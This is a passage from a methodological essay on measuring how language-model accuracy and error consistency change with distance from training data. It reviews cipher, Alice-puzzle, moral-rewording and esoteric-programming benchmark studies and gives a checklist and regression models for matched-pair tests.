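The medium- and low-probability sentences contain exactly the same words, so rare vocabulary can't explain a difference between the two sets. But an ordinary sentence makes letters easier to guess during decoding, as when "buildin" suggests a final "g", and a shuffled sentence helps less. People might also decode probable sentences more accurately. McCoy and colleagues did not test people, and say they can't make strong claims about whether models differ from humans here.

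In a shift cipher, shifts of 13 and 12 differ in more than frequency. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, moving 13 places forward gives the same letter as moving 13 places back. A model that confuses the directions will still decode a shift of 13 correctly but will fail on a shift of 12. A fairer test compares a shift of 2 with shifts of 1 and 3, which should be about as hard but are more common. GPT-4 scored below 3% on the shift of 2.

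Different versions of Pig Latin come closest to varying familiarity without varying difficulty. All of them turn "frog" into "ogfray", but they add different endings to words that begin with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "andyay", "andhay" or just "anday". McCoy and colleagues counted 68 mentions of the "-way" rule in the Pile, 46 of "-ay", 26 of "-yay" and 8 of "-hay". They added "-say", which never occurred. Writing "andsay" seems to take no more skill than writing "andway". GPT-4 got 42% right with the most common ending and 23% with a rare one. The ending significantly affected four of the five models when they wrote Pig Latin, but only two when they translated it back into English.

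These results support the accuracy claim for models from 2023 and early 2024, and the best-matched pairs also support the causal claim. The study did not test the scatter claim, because it ran the models at temperature zero and reported accuracy rather than agreement between repeated attempts.

The examples of wrong answers look orderly, though. In one test, the researchers replaced one word in a probable sentence, giving "their names were chanted for security reasons", and encoded the result. GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the more probable sentence more often than they gave the correct one. On rare shifts, models often answered with well-known quotations, and GPT-4 once decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be". These quotations resemble the fallback answers that Kang and colleagues produced by fine-tuning, except that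 the models apparently picked up the quotations from ordinary text.

### What changed with reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason step by step before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version on some of the same tasks. Of the gaps between conditions, the one between common and rare tasks shrank most. On the original items, o1 scored about the same on both tasks in each pair, while earlier models' scores had differed widely on at least some pairs.

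Output probability still affected accuracy. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4, although o1 was much more accurate overall.

Equal scores on the common and rare tasks could also mean that the items were too easy to reveal a difference. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two tasks harder. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters. It sorted these lists better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers with less probable answers, it did better with the more common shift of 13 than with the rarer shift of 12. So o1 was still sensitive to task frequency, at least on harder items.

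The length of o1's reasoning served as a second measure. OpenAI hid the reasoning but reported how many tokens it contained. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used far more tokens for the rarer cipher. On the other three pairs, it used about the same number for both versions.

Reasoning length is therefore useful when accuracy is too high to vary, but it is an imperfect measure of difficulty. An improbable sentence may split into more tokens than a probable one, so a model that drafts such an answer several times will use more tokens even if no step is harder. Hägele and colleagues also found that longer reasoning went with higher error-incoherence. Far items may therefore lead to longer reasoning, which may in turn lead to more varied errors. In that case, comparing only attempts of equal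 length would remove part of the effect of distance.

### A later cipher test

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) comes closest to repeating the experiment. Musawi and Lu wrote 25 texts in ordinary English and 25 made of nonsense words, and asked models to encode and decode them with various shifts. The Llama 3.1 models and the smaller Qwen2.5 model solved none of the published conditions, and Qwen2.5-32B solved only a few texts. The table gives results for GPT-4o, which they tested in December 2024 without requiring an output format.

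| Task and text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

GPT-4o decoded nonsense words no worse with a shift of 6 or 9 than with the more common shift of 3, which suggests that larger shifts aren't harder to calculate. The decline on English text is thus more likely to reflect familiarity, as Musawi and Lu argue. But with only 25 texts per cell, each percentage has a standard error of up to 10 points, so the test could have missed a moderate decline on nonsense.

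GPT-4o wrote out its letter-by-letter working when it decoded but gave only the final answer when it encoded. The large difference between the two tasks may therefore come from the working rather than from how common each task is. A tester should ask for the same kind of response to both items in a pair.

The scoring also makes small differences look large, because a text counts as correct only if every letter is right. If a model gets each letter right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it gets all $n$ letters right with probability $q^n$. For 50 letters, this is about 61% when $q$ is 0.99 and 36% when $q$ is 0.98. So a rare task can lower accuracy by about 25 percentage points while adding only one error per 100 letters, and a far text that is a few letters longer than its partner will look harder just because of its length. Also reporting the share of wrong letters, as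 Musawi and Lu did, makes such cases easier to recognise.

Nobody appears to have published results from the full set of matched cipher tests for a 2026 frontier model. Such models would probably score close to 100% on the original items, especially if they could run code. A repeat would need to use harder items, deny the model access to code, and compare reasoning lengths.

### Changing the rules or the numbers

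Another way to make a familiar task rare is to change one of its rules. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues compared default tasks with counterfactual ones, which keep the procedure but replace a usual assumption. In one task, models had to work out what a Python program would do if Python numbered list items from one instead of zero. McCoy and colleagues report that the models did better on the default versions. Their own study reached compatible conclusions with different tasks.

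A counterfactual task is less common than its default version, and the usual rule also supplies a ready but wrong answer. A model can fail because it has had too little practice with the new rule or because it slips back into the old one. A model that slips back will give the default answer repeatedly, while one that lacks practice may give many different answers. The function $\tfrac{7}{5}x + 31$ has no such default version, so it is a better test of unfamiliarity alone, though a model might still confuse it with the temperature formula.

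A tester can also keep a problem's wording and change only its numbers. GSM-Symbolic (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, did this with templates made from GSM8K's school mathematics problems. A model that has memorised a published problem should do worse when the numbers change. But the new problem is almost as familiar as the old one, because the wording and method stay the same. Such templates are therefore better for detecting memorised answers than for testing how a model behaves far from its training data.

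### The Alice in Wonderland problems

Changing a few numbers can still have a dramatic effect. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, built a short puzzle from a template. Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is $M + 1$, because Alice is also his sister. They tested four versions:

1. Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters (answer: 7).
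2. She has 2 sisters and 4 brothers (answer: 3).
3. She has 4 sisters and 1 brother (answer: 5).
4. She has 4 brothers and 1 sister (answer: 2).

GPT-4 was right nearly every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3. Most other models of the time averaged below 20%, and several large ones never gave a correct answer. The large swings persisted when the researchers changed the instructions that followed the question.

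To find out which step was failing, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the story and asked other questions about it: how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. They chose numbers that again gave correct answers of 7, 3, 5 and 2. Most models answered nearly all of these correctly, including some that had completely failed the original. The question about girls has the same answer as the original question, $M + 1$. The models could evidently read the story and do the addition, and the size of the answer didn't cause the failures.

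Their wrong answers tended to cluster. On version 3, the most common wrong answer was 4, which leaves Alice out, and the stronger models almost always answered 4 or 5. Taking the majority answer of 60 attempts would have made the results worse. GPT-4 therefore performed unevenly across the four versions but answered fairly consistently on the two extreme ones. Weaker models, such as Llama 3 8B, gave a wider range of numbers.

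### Objections to the Alice problems

Sampling noise can't explain swings this large, because a success rate over 60 attempts has a standard error of at most 6.5 percentage points. But the original problem had only four versions, and the later ones had at most six. Repeating four items many times measures the success rate on those items precisely but provides little evidence about family puzzles in general. Nezhurina and colleagues call the small number and variety of versions a key limitation.

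A reader might also object that the question is ambiguous, since Alice's brother could have half-sisters who aren't her sisters. The researchers addressed this with a version about friends, which states that everyone in it is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. That version still produced large swings. Ambiguity could also explain the swings only if it affected some numbers much more than others.

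The versions may not be equally difficult. Nezhurina and colleagues say that only the numbers change, but versions 1 and 4 mention brothers first, and versions 2 and 3 mention sisters first. Order alone can't explain the results, because when the researchers added the sentence "Alice is female", GPT-4o did well on versions 2 and 4 and badly on 1 and 3. The number of sisters fits better, since in many of the reported examples models did well when the story had few girls or women besides Alice and badly when it had many.

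| Model | Problem | High accuracy | Low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Sisters | 1 sister: near 100% | 4 sisters: near 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Female friends | 1 friend: nearly 100% | 6 friends: 20% |
| OpenThinker-32B | Female friends | 2 or 4 friends: near 100% | 6 friends: near 0% |
| o3-mini | Female colleagues | 1 colleague: above 90% | 6 colleagues: below 10% |

The results for OpenThinker-32B, an open reasoning model, come from *OpenThoughts* (2025), which took 100 samples per version. Although the pattern has exceptions, such as Llama 2 70B, which succeeded only on the version with four sisters, it suggests that much of the apparent patchiness is predictable.

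Families with six sisters are surely rarer in text than families with one, so distance could explain the pattern, but difficulty could too. In the problem about colleagues, two groups share one member, Matilda, who is one of Alice's female colleagues. This may be easier to see when Alice has only one female colleague than when she has six. A tester could separate the two explanations by counting how often each family size appears in public text and having people solve every version. The studies did neither, so they don't show that distance causes the large swings in accuracy on the Alice problems.

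Nezhurina and colleagues contrast their results with GSM-Symbolic, where GPT-4o's accuracy varied by only 0.07, compared with 0.67 on the Alice problem. They suspect that problems like those in GSM8K had leaked into the training data. But GSM-Symbolic compares averages over whole sets of problems, so accuracy on many individual problems could vary widely without changing the average much, because the rises and falls largely cancel.

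### When a test becomes familiar

Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared a month after the first version of the Alice study and solved three of the four versions every time. But it did much worse on a new template, about siblings called Alice and Bob, that requires similar reasoning. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that its developer had trained it on the published problem.

They couldn't check this, but they could reproduce the pattern. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples made from the original template, its accuracy on that problem rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but still did badly on the new template. This comes close to a test of the causal claim, because the items stayed the same while their familiarity changed. But the training examples included the tested versions, so the model may have learned those answers or the rule "add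 one" instead of getting better at reasoning about families.

Newer models did better on the simpler problems. In the revised study, o1-preview was close to 100% on the original and on the new template, and both o1-preview and o3-mini were steady on the version about friends. On the problem about colleagues, o1-preview was right less than 60% of the time on one version and more than 80% on another, and o3-mini's accuracy varied much more. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) still reports strong fluctuations in reasoning models, but the models it names, including DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and o3-mini, date from early 2025 or before. Anyone who wants to apply the result to the frontier models of late 2026 will have to write new templates and repeat the tests on those models.

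### Similar words, different meaning

Schröder and colleagues started with texts they assumed to be familiar and changed the meaning a great deal by changing as few words or letters as possible. They reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies in this way. Each of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded set on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times, after being shown some rated examples. The instructions warned both people and models that strange wording was not a mistake.

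| Change to the scenario | Mean human rating | Mean GPT-4o-mini rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame him" became "shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release "wrongfully" convicted prisoners became "rightfully" | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing an elevator on an elderly "neighbor" became "mosquito" | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill "stray cats" became "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

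Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The other models' ratings changed by 0.75 to 1.25 points, more than GPT-4o-mini's but still less than people's. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and human ratings fell from 0.99 on the original scenarios to 0.53 on the reworded ones.

This is good evidence that these models can miss a small change in wording that matters. It fits the conjecture poorly, because the errors are consistent and the new texts are nearly identical to the old ones. As the scatter claim predicts, repeated ratings from GPT-4o-mini varied more on the reworded scenarios, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.2 points compared with less than 0.1 on the originals. But that variation is tiny compared with an error of several points, and the original ratings had less room to vary because they were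 closer to the ends of the scale. The least stable rating was for an original scenario, giving someone a coat when it was cold, with a standard deviation of 2.47.

Some of the reworded scenarios may be far from the training data as combinations of ideas, even though their wording is close to it. That could defend the conjecture in the case of closing an elevator on an elderly mosquito, but hardly in the case of shaving a beard. The failure looks more like GPT-4's error of turning "chanted" into "changed". In both cases, the unusual text is very close to a familiar one, and the model responds as if it had received the familiar one. Being close to a well-known text can therefore cause an error, and the error will tend to be the same each time.

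The rewording was meant to change the right answer, so the original and reworded scenarios are not matched pairs. People also disagreed more about the reworded versions. The standard deviation of their ratings for the beard scenario rose from 1.80 to 2.26, so the average rating of the reworded version is less clearly a correct answer.

### A checklist for writing pairs

1. Choose one measure of distance and change only that. If the pair varies how common a task is, give both versions answers that are equally common.
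2. Write out the full solution to each item. The solutions should have the same number of steps, and the answers should have the same length and the same number of options.
3. Run both texts through a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. If the far item splits into many more pieces, choose different words.
4. Count both versions in two public corpora. Keep the pair only if one is at least 100 times as common as the other in both.
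5. State the rule completely in both prompts, so that the far item doesn't test whether the model knows what an unusual name means.
6. Look for a well-known text or rule that suggests a wrong answer to the far item. If there is one, put the pair in a separate group, because it tests whether the model can resist a familiar answer.
7. Have people who know neither version solve both. Drop pairs on which they disagree about the answer, or on which one version takes them much longer.
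8. Train a small model from scratch on equal numbers of examples of both versions, if resources allow. If it learns one much more slowly, the versions are not equally hard for a model.
9. Try the items on the model to be tested and aim for accuracy between about 30% and 70% on the near versions. Make both versions harder in the same way if the scores are too high.
10. Use many templates with a few pairs each, not one template with many numbers. A flaw in a single template affects every item made from it.
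11. Turn off web search and code execution, ask for working on both versions or neither, and record the length of the reasoning. Use the model's default sampling settings and make repeated attempts, so that the same pairs can also test the scatter claim.
12. Keep the items private and write new templates for each new generation of models. To catch accidental copies of public problems, use a rule like the one in *OpenThoughts*, which rejects a text that shares any run of 13 tokens with a known one or matches it closely character by character.

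## A worked case: programming in unfamiliar languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) applied the matched-pair design to programming on a large scale. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems and asked models to solve each one in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which were invented as puzzles or jokes rather than for practical work. They published the benchmark in March and later revised it. In June, members of the same group tested agents that could run code, using four of the languages, and the best agents solved nearly every problem.

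### The proxy

Sharma and Chopra counted public code repositories because they couldn't count the Brainfuck programs in a closed model's training data. Repository owners on GitHub, a code-sharing site, can label their repositories with topics such as "python" or "brainfuck". In May 2026, 684,596 repositories had the Python label and 648,084 had the JavaScript label.

| Language | How it works | Repositories | Times rarer than Python |
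|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them | 2,028 | 338 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as code | 125 | 5,477 |
| Befunge-98 | The code fills a grid, and execution can move through it in four directions | 86 | 7,960 |
| Unlambda | There are no variables, only functions applied to functions | 25 | 27,384 |
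| Shakespeare | The program is a play, and the characters' lines do the arithmetic | 11 | 62,236 |

Labels are optional, so these counts are too low. Sharma and Chopra argue that every language is undercounted by the same proportion, which leaves the ratios intact, but hobbyists may be more likely to label a Brainfuck project than companies are to label a Python one. A repository with the Brainfuck label may also have hardly any Brainfuck in it, because it contains an interpreter (a program that runs Brainfuck code) written in Python.

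Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) counted files in an open collection of code for the June study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. Brainfuck files were about 100,000 times rarer than Python files, compared with 338 times in the other count. Befunge-98 and Whitespace files were about a million times rarer, and Shakespeare files ten million times. The two counts rank the languages in the same order of rarity but differ by a factor of 100 or more on how rare each one is.

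By either count, all the esoteric languages are over 100 times rarer than Python, so it is reasonable to call Python near the training data and the others far from it. But the counts don't distinguish Whitespace from Befunge-98, and they leave out post-training data. Sharma and Chopra plausibly argue that no developer would pay to train a model on languages without commercial value, but a developer could produce exercises in these languages cheaply, because an interpreter can check the answers automatically.

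### Accuracy without tools

The problems are divided into four difficulty levels, with 20 problems in each. An easy problem might ask for the sum of two integers, and an extra-hard one for the last survivor when people standing in a circle drop out one by one. Models received documentation for the language along with the problem. A program counted as correct only if it printed exactly the right output on all six tests.

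GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 also had the best score in any esoteric language, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter. No model solved a problem above the easy level in any of the five esoteric languages.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt made little difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but their published scores give a gain of only 0.25 points. Across five models and five languages, the total solved rose from 26 to 31 out of 2,000. According to the main text, the examples give away no solutions, but an appendix lists them under the numbers of three of the 80 problems. If the appendix is right, a model could have solved three problems in every language by copying, yet no model solved any in Whitespace.

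It is also unclear which models produced these scores. Sharma and Chopra named GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking in the March version, but GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 in the revised version. All 75 scores for these three models are identical in the two versions, although a new run would almost certainly have changed some of them. This doesn't cast doubt on the size of the gap between Python and the esoteric languages, but it makes comparisons that depend on the exact model unreliable.

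### Two kinds of error

Sharma and Chopra sorted GPT-5.4's failures by the stage at which they happened. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, the interpreter rejected 70–100% of the programs before running them because of syntax errors, such as a Shakespeare character speaking before entering the stage. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the interpreter rejected only 15–20%, and 35–60% ran but printed the wrong output. In these logic errors, the model typically chose a suitable method but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as moving one memory cell too far.

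Sharma and Chopra attribute the two kinds of error to different amounts of training data. They suggest that a model with very little data on a language can't write valid code, and that a model with somewhat more can write valid code but can't express the algorithm. Their repository counts don't fit this well, because Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace yet is in their better-covered group. The project page for *EsoLang-Bench* also gives different error figures, perhaps because it covers other models or prompts. In those figures, most errors in both Befunge-98 and Shakespeare are crashes during execution. But both sets of figures show mostly logic errors in Brainfuck and mostly syntax errors in Unlambda.

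Some of the failures in Whitespace may come from how models present their code rather than from ignorance of the language. Models often put an English introduction or formatting marks around the code, even when the prompt told them to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks. According to one appendix, the interpreter rejects any program that contains visible characters. According to another, the language ignores them, but even then the spaces between English words would count as commands.

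### Eight attempts at each problem

To check whether the models had just been unlucky, Sharma and Chopra had each one attempt every problem eight times, without examples or feedback, at a temperature high enough for the attempts to differ. In 14 of the 25 combinations of model and language, every attempt failed. Overall, a model solved a problem at least once in only 37 of 2,000 cases.

Eight failures on one problem are weak evidence, since a model with a 30% chance of success will fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. But each combination that scored zero failed all 640 attempts, so its average success rate is almost certainly below 0.5%. Anyone who had seen a few of these results could have predicted the rest, so the models were failing consistently, not erratically.

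That counts against the idea that models far from their training data succeed and fail at random. It doesn't fully test the scatter claim, because eight wrong programs can be wrong in eight different ways. Someone could check this by running all eight on the same inputs and comparing what they print. Sharma and Chopra say they will release the raw programs, which would make this check possible at least for Brainfuck and Befunge-98, where most of the programs run.

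### The same languages with tools

An agent is a model inside a program that lets it take actions, such as editing files and running commands. Sharma and colleagues gave six agents a workspace, a command line and an interpreter for each language. The agents worked through the 80 problems in order. They could test their programs as often as they liked and had three chances to submit each solution to hidden tests. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

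| Agent's model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

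("xhigh" is a reasoning-effort setting.) On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary software repairs, the same six agents scored within 6.6 percentage points of each other.

Access to an interpreter alone can't explain the high scores. In the first study, five rounds of interpreter feedback raised the number of Brainfuck problems GPT-5.4 solved only from two to five. The March version also included two coding agents with older models, which scored 13.8% and 12.5% on Brainfuck.

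The strongest agents in the June study succeeded largely by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, instead of writing that code directly. Sharma and colleagues call this strategy metaprogramming, and nothing in the prompt suggested it.

Opus 4.6 turned to this strategy on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers. Brainfuck has no command for reading a number, so it reads "12" as the characters 1 and 2, and each memory cell holds only values from 0 to 255. Opus first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python library that named the memory cells, tracked the current position and stored numbers digit by digit. With this library it generated a 24,500-character program that passed every test, and it reused the library on later problems.

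A shorter solution surely exists, but writing code this long by hand is risky because, as with the cipher texts, one wrong character can spoil the whole answer. A Python function that generates a piece of Brainfuck correctly will do so every time the agent calls it.

To test how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues banned them. On Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Both also dropped sharply on Befunge-98. But the researchers enforced the ban partly by removing the command line, which agents can also use to run many tests at once, for example, so the loss of generators may not explain the whole drop. The choice of Python hardly mattered. With generators written in JavaScript, GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems and Opus 4.6 solved 63. With Rust, they solved 79 and 55.

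Telling weaker agents about the strategy didn't help them. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both before and after the researchers gave it written advice based on Opus's approach. They then supplied a small library of general functions for generating code, without solutions to any of the problems. Sonnet's score rose from 12 to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5's rose only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini had evidently done poorly because they couldn't build such a library, not because they hadn't thought of using one.

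Tools therefore change how far a problem is from the training data in practice. An agent that uses Python to generate Brainfuck code turns most of a Brainfuck problem into a much more familiar Python problem. Judging distance by the target language alone would overestimate how much unfamiliar work the agent has to do. Testers have reason to switch tools off if they want to measure the effect of distance on the model itself, and to leave them on if they want to know how a product will behave in use.

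### How repeatable the agents were

Sharma and colleagues ran every combination of agent and language three times from a fresh start, and the number of solved problems never varied by more than 2 out of 80. Sonnet, for example, solved 56, 56 and 55 problems in Shakespeare. If Sonnet had the same 70% chance of solving each problem, its totals would have had a standard deviation of about four.

The small variation suggests that each agent solved much the same problems every time. If an agent solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and its results on different problems are independent, the variance of its total is

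$$\text{Var}(\text{total}) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

The variance of the published totals, averaged over the 24 combinations, is 0.25. Two runs disagree about problem $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so if the results within a run were independent, two runs would disagree on average about only half a problem out of 80. The results aren't independent, because an agent can reuse its library. But reuse should tend to make problems succeed or fail together, which would increase the variance of the totals, so the true disagreement is probably smaller.

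Even Kimi K2.5 and Haiku 4.5, which failed most of the problems in languages other than Whitespace, were this steady. But the totals don't show whether an agent's failed programs resembled each other, as was also true in the eight-attempt test.

### Scarcity or awkwardness?

If scarcity of training data caused the failures, models should do worse in the rarer languages. The table compares each language's rarity with the best score in that language in the first study and the six agents' average score in the second.

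| Language | Times rarer than Python | Best score without a workspace | Average of six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 338 | 6.2% | 35.0% |
| Whitespace | 5,477 | 0% | 83.5% |
| Befunge-98 | 7,960 | 11.2% | 47.5% |
| Unlambda | 27,384 | 1.2% | Not tested |
| Shakespeare | 62,236 | 2.5% | 48.1% |

Accuracy wasn't consistently lower for rarer languages in either study. Whitespace was the only language that no model could use at all in the first study, but it was the easiest for every agent in the second. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the five, but five of the six agents got their lowest or joint-lowest score on it. The rank correlation between how common a language is and how well models did is 0.1 in the first study and −0.4 in the second, though with so few languages neither is distinguishable from zero.

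The design of the languages explains this pattern better. Apart from its invisible characters, Whitespace is quite conventional. It has commands for reading a number, adding two numbers and printing the result. A short script that translates named commands into spaces, tabs and line breaks removes most of the awkwardness, and Opus wrote one before starting the first problem. In Brainfuck, an agent still has to build arithmetic by repeatedly adding or subtracting one, whatever notation it uses.

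Sharma and Chopra respond in an appendix to the objection that the problems are simply too hard, whatever the training data. They argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain single-digit scores, because AI systems have solved olympiad problems and discovered new algorithms. But the Python results had already shown that these 80 problems are easy. The more serious objection is that the languages themselves are hard to write in, and the olympiad comparison doesn't address it because olympiad proofs don't have to be written in a language like Brainfuck.

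Two of their other arguments are stronger. They point out that models stay accurate in Rust and similar languages, which are less common than Python. But Rust is also far more convenient than Brainfuck, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from that of awkwardness. They also cite a test of recognising convex functions, in which scores declined gradually from about 1.0 to about 0.2 as the functions became more deeply nested. In the esoteric languages, by contrast, every model scored zero above the easy level. That sudden drop could equally mean that every problem above that level needs a longer program than these models can write by hand.

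Sharma and Chopra conclude in the appendix that scarcity is the main factor, but in the main text they call the deliberately exotic syntax the more important of two reasons why the benchmark is hard. They concede that establishing the cause would require a controlled experiment, and they make no claim about how human programmers would do. One of them solved most of the problems using only the documentation and the interpreters, which shows that those problems are solvable but not that they are as easy as in Python.

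The conclusions became more cautious over time. An early abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* attributed scores on ordinary benchmarks to "memorization rather than genuine reasoning". The revised abstract drops that phrase. The June study claims only that the languages are rare in public code, and makes no formal claim that they are outside the training distribution.

Rare languages built for practical use, such as the symbolic algebra language FORM, give better evidence about scarcity. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), no model tested without documentation wrote a valid FORM program on a set of 100 tasks or on a second set of 44. On a third set, whose tasks are closer to general symbolic programming, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9%. The zeros suggest that rarity alone can prevent a model from writing valid code when it has no manual, while the third set shows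 how much the result depends on the tasks. However, the paper infers from the low scores that FORM hardly appears in the training data, so using those scores as evidence for the conjecture is circular. An independent count of public FORM code would avoid this problem.

*Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) used Cangjie, a new language of conventional design, to separate learning a language from solving hard algorithmic problems. An agent that could consult the documentation and run its code did significantly better than models that were trained further on the language or given automatically retrieved reference text. Tools can therefore help with an unfamiliar language even when it was not designed to be awkward.

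### When examples help

Solved examples did help in an earlier study of other esoteric languages. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, from 2025, tested models on Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. The researchers had models write solutions, checked them by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. Accuracy rose from 16.67% to 30.82% on one Pyth test and from 51% to 65% on a Minipy test.

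Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to the languages' resemblance to Python. They describe all four as derived from Python, so an example can show a model how to adapt what it already knows, whereas the model knows nothing similar to Brainfuck or Unlambda. That description fits at least Pyth and Minipy, the two languages with reported gains. If the explanation is right, a language's rarity matters less than its resemblance to a common one. Repository counts would then be the wrong measure of distance, because they would place Pyth far from the training data even though its nearest training example is similar to it.

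But the two studies also differ in their examples and starting scores. The 2025 examples solved problems similar to those in the test, while Sharma and Chopra used the same three beginners' programs for every problem in a given language. A model that already solves half the problems in Minipy is close to solving many of the others, so a little help can raise its score. In Whitespace, where every program failed, examples could have taught the models a good deal without changing the score.

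### Changing only the symbols

A tester could separate the effect of scarce training data from the effect of an awkward language by inventing new versions of existing languages. For example, the tester could replace Brainfuck's eight symbols with eight others and list the new symbols in the prompt. Every program would keep the same length and the same steps, so the new version would be just as awkward as Brainfuck, but it would have no repositories. Renaming Python's keywords would similarly create a language that is rare but convenient.

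| | Common notation | Invented notation |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient language | Python | Python with new keywords |
| Awkward language | Brainfuck | Brainfuck with new symbols |

The difference within each row would estimate the effect of unfamiliar notation. The difference within each column would mostly reflect awkwardness, but also rarity, because Brainfuck is much rarer than Python. The usual checks on matched pairs, such as similar token counts and moderate accuracy on the near version, still apply. The comparison would also have to run without a command line, because an agent could otherwise write a one-line script to translate the new notation back into the old.

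## Analysing the results

A test with matched pairs, such as Python and Python with new keywords, produces a count of right answers and a list of wrong answers for each item. The tester then has to check whether the count or the wrong answers change with distance from the training data, after allowing for other things that make an item hard.

### Two regressions

Suppose the model attempts each item 30 times, and let $p_i$ be its chance of getting item $i$ right on one attempt, so that its error rate is $1-p_i$. A regression estimates how an outcome changes with one quantity while the others stay the same. The first one is for error:

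$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_d d_i + \beta_b b_i + \beta_a a_i + \beta_\ell \ell_i + u_{t(i)} + v_i.$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Baseline log-odds of a right answer |
| $d_i$ | Estimated distance, such as the logarithm of a count in public text |
| $b_i$ | Difficulty, such as the average time people need to solve the item |
| $a_i$ | Length of the right answer in tokens |
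| $\ell_i$ | Logarithm of the model's average number of reasoning tokens |
| $u_{t(i)}$ | An adjustment shared by all items from template $t$ |
| $v_i$ | An adjustment shared by all attempts at item $i$ |

If the accuracy claim is true, $\beta_d$ should be negative. If $\beta_d$ is −0.5, the model's accuracy on an item would fall from 50% to 38% if the item were one unit further from the training data.

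The second regression has the same terms, but its outcome is error-incoherence $I_i$, the share of an item's error that comes from inconsistency:

$$I_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_d d_i + \gamma_b b_i + \gamma_a a_i + \gamma_\ell \ell_i + u'_{t(i)} + e_i.$$

Here $e_i$ is the remaining noise. Each item should count in proportion to its total error, so that items without errors drop out.

This second regression can't decide the scatter claim alone. Let $s_i$ be the chance that two wrong attempts at item $i$ disagree. Two attempts disagree if one is right and the other wrong, which has probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, or if both are wrong in different ways, which has probability $(1-p_i)^2 s_i$. In the squared-error version, the total error is $2(1-p_i)$. Dividing gives

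$$I_i = p_i + \frac{(1-p_i)\,s_i}{2}.$$

This is why error-incoherence can fall even when the wrong answers become more scattered. To judge the claim about scatter, the tester should rerun the regression with $s_i$ as the outcome.

The model's accuracy on the familiar version of an item is a good control for difficulty, but only in a regression on the far versions. For a near version, the same accuracy would be both predictor and outcome. Reasoning length, $\ell_i$, may itself depend on distance, so the tester should run each regression with and without it. The regression without it gives the whole effect of distance, and the one with it gives the effect that remains between items with similar reasoning lengths.

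### Error bars for items that share a template

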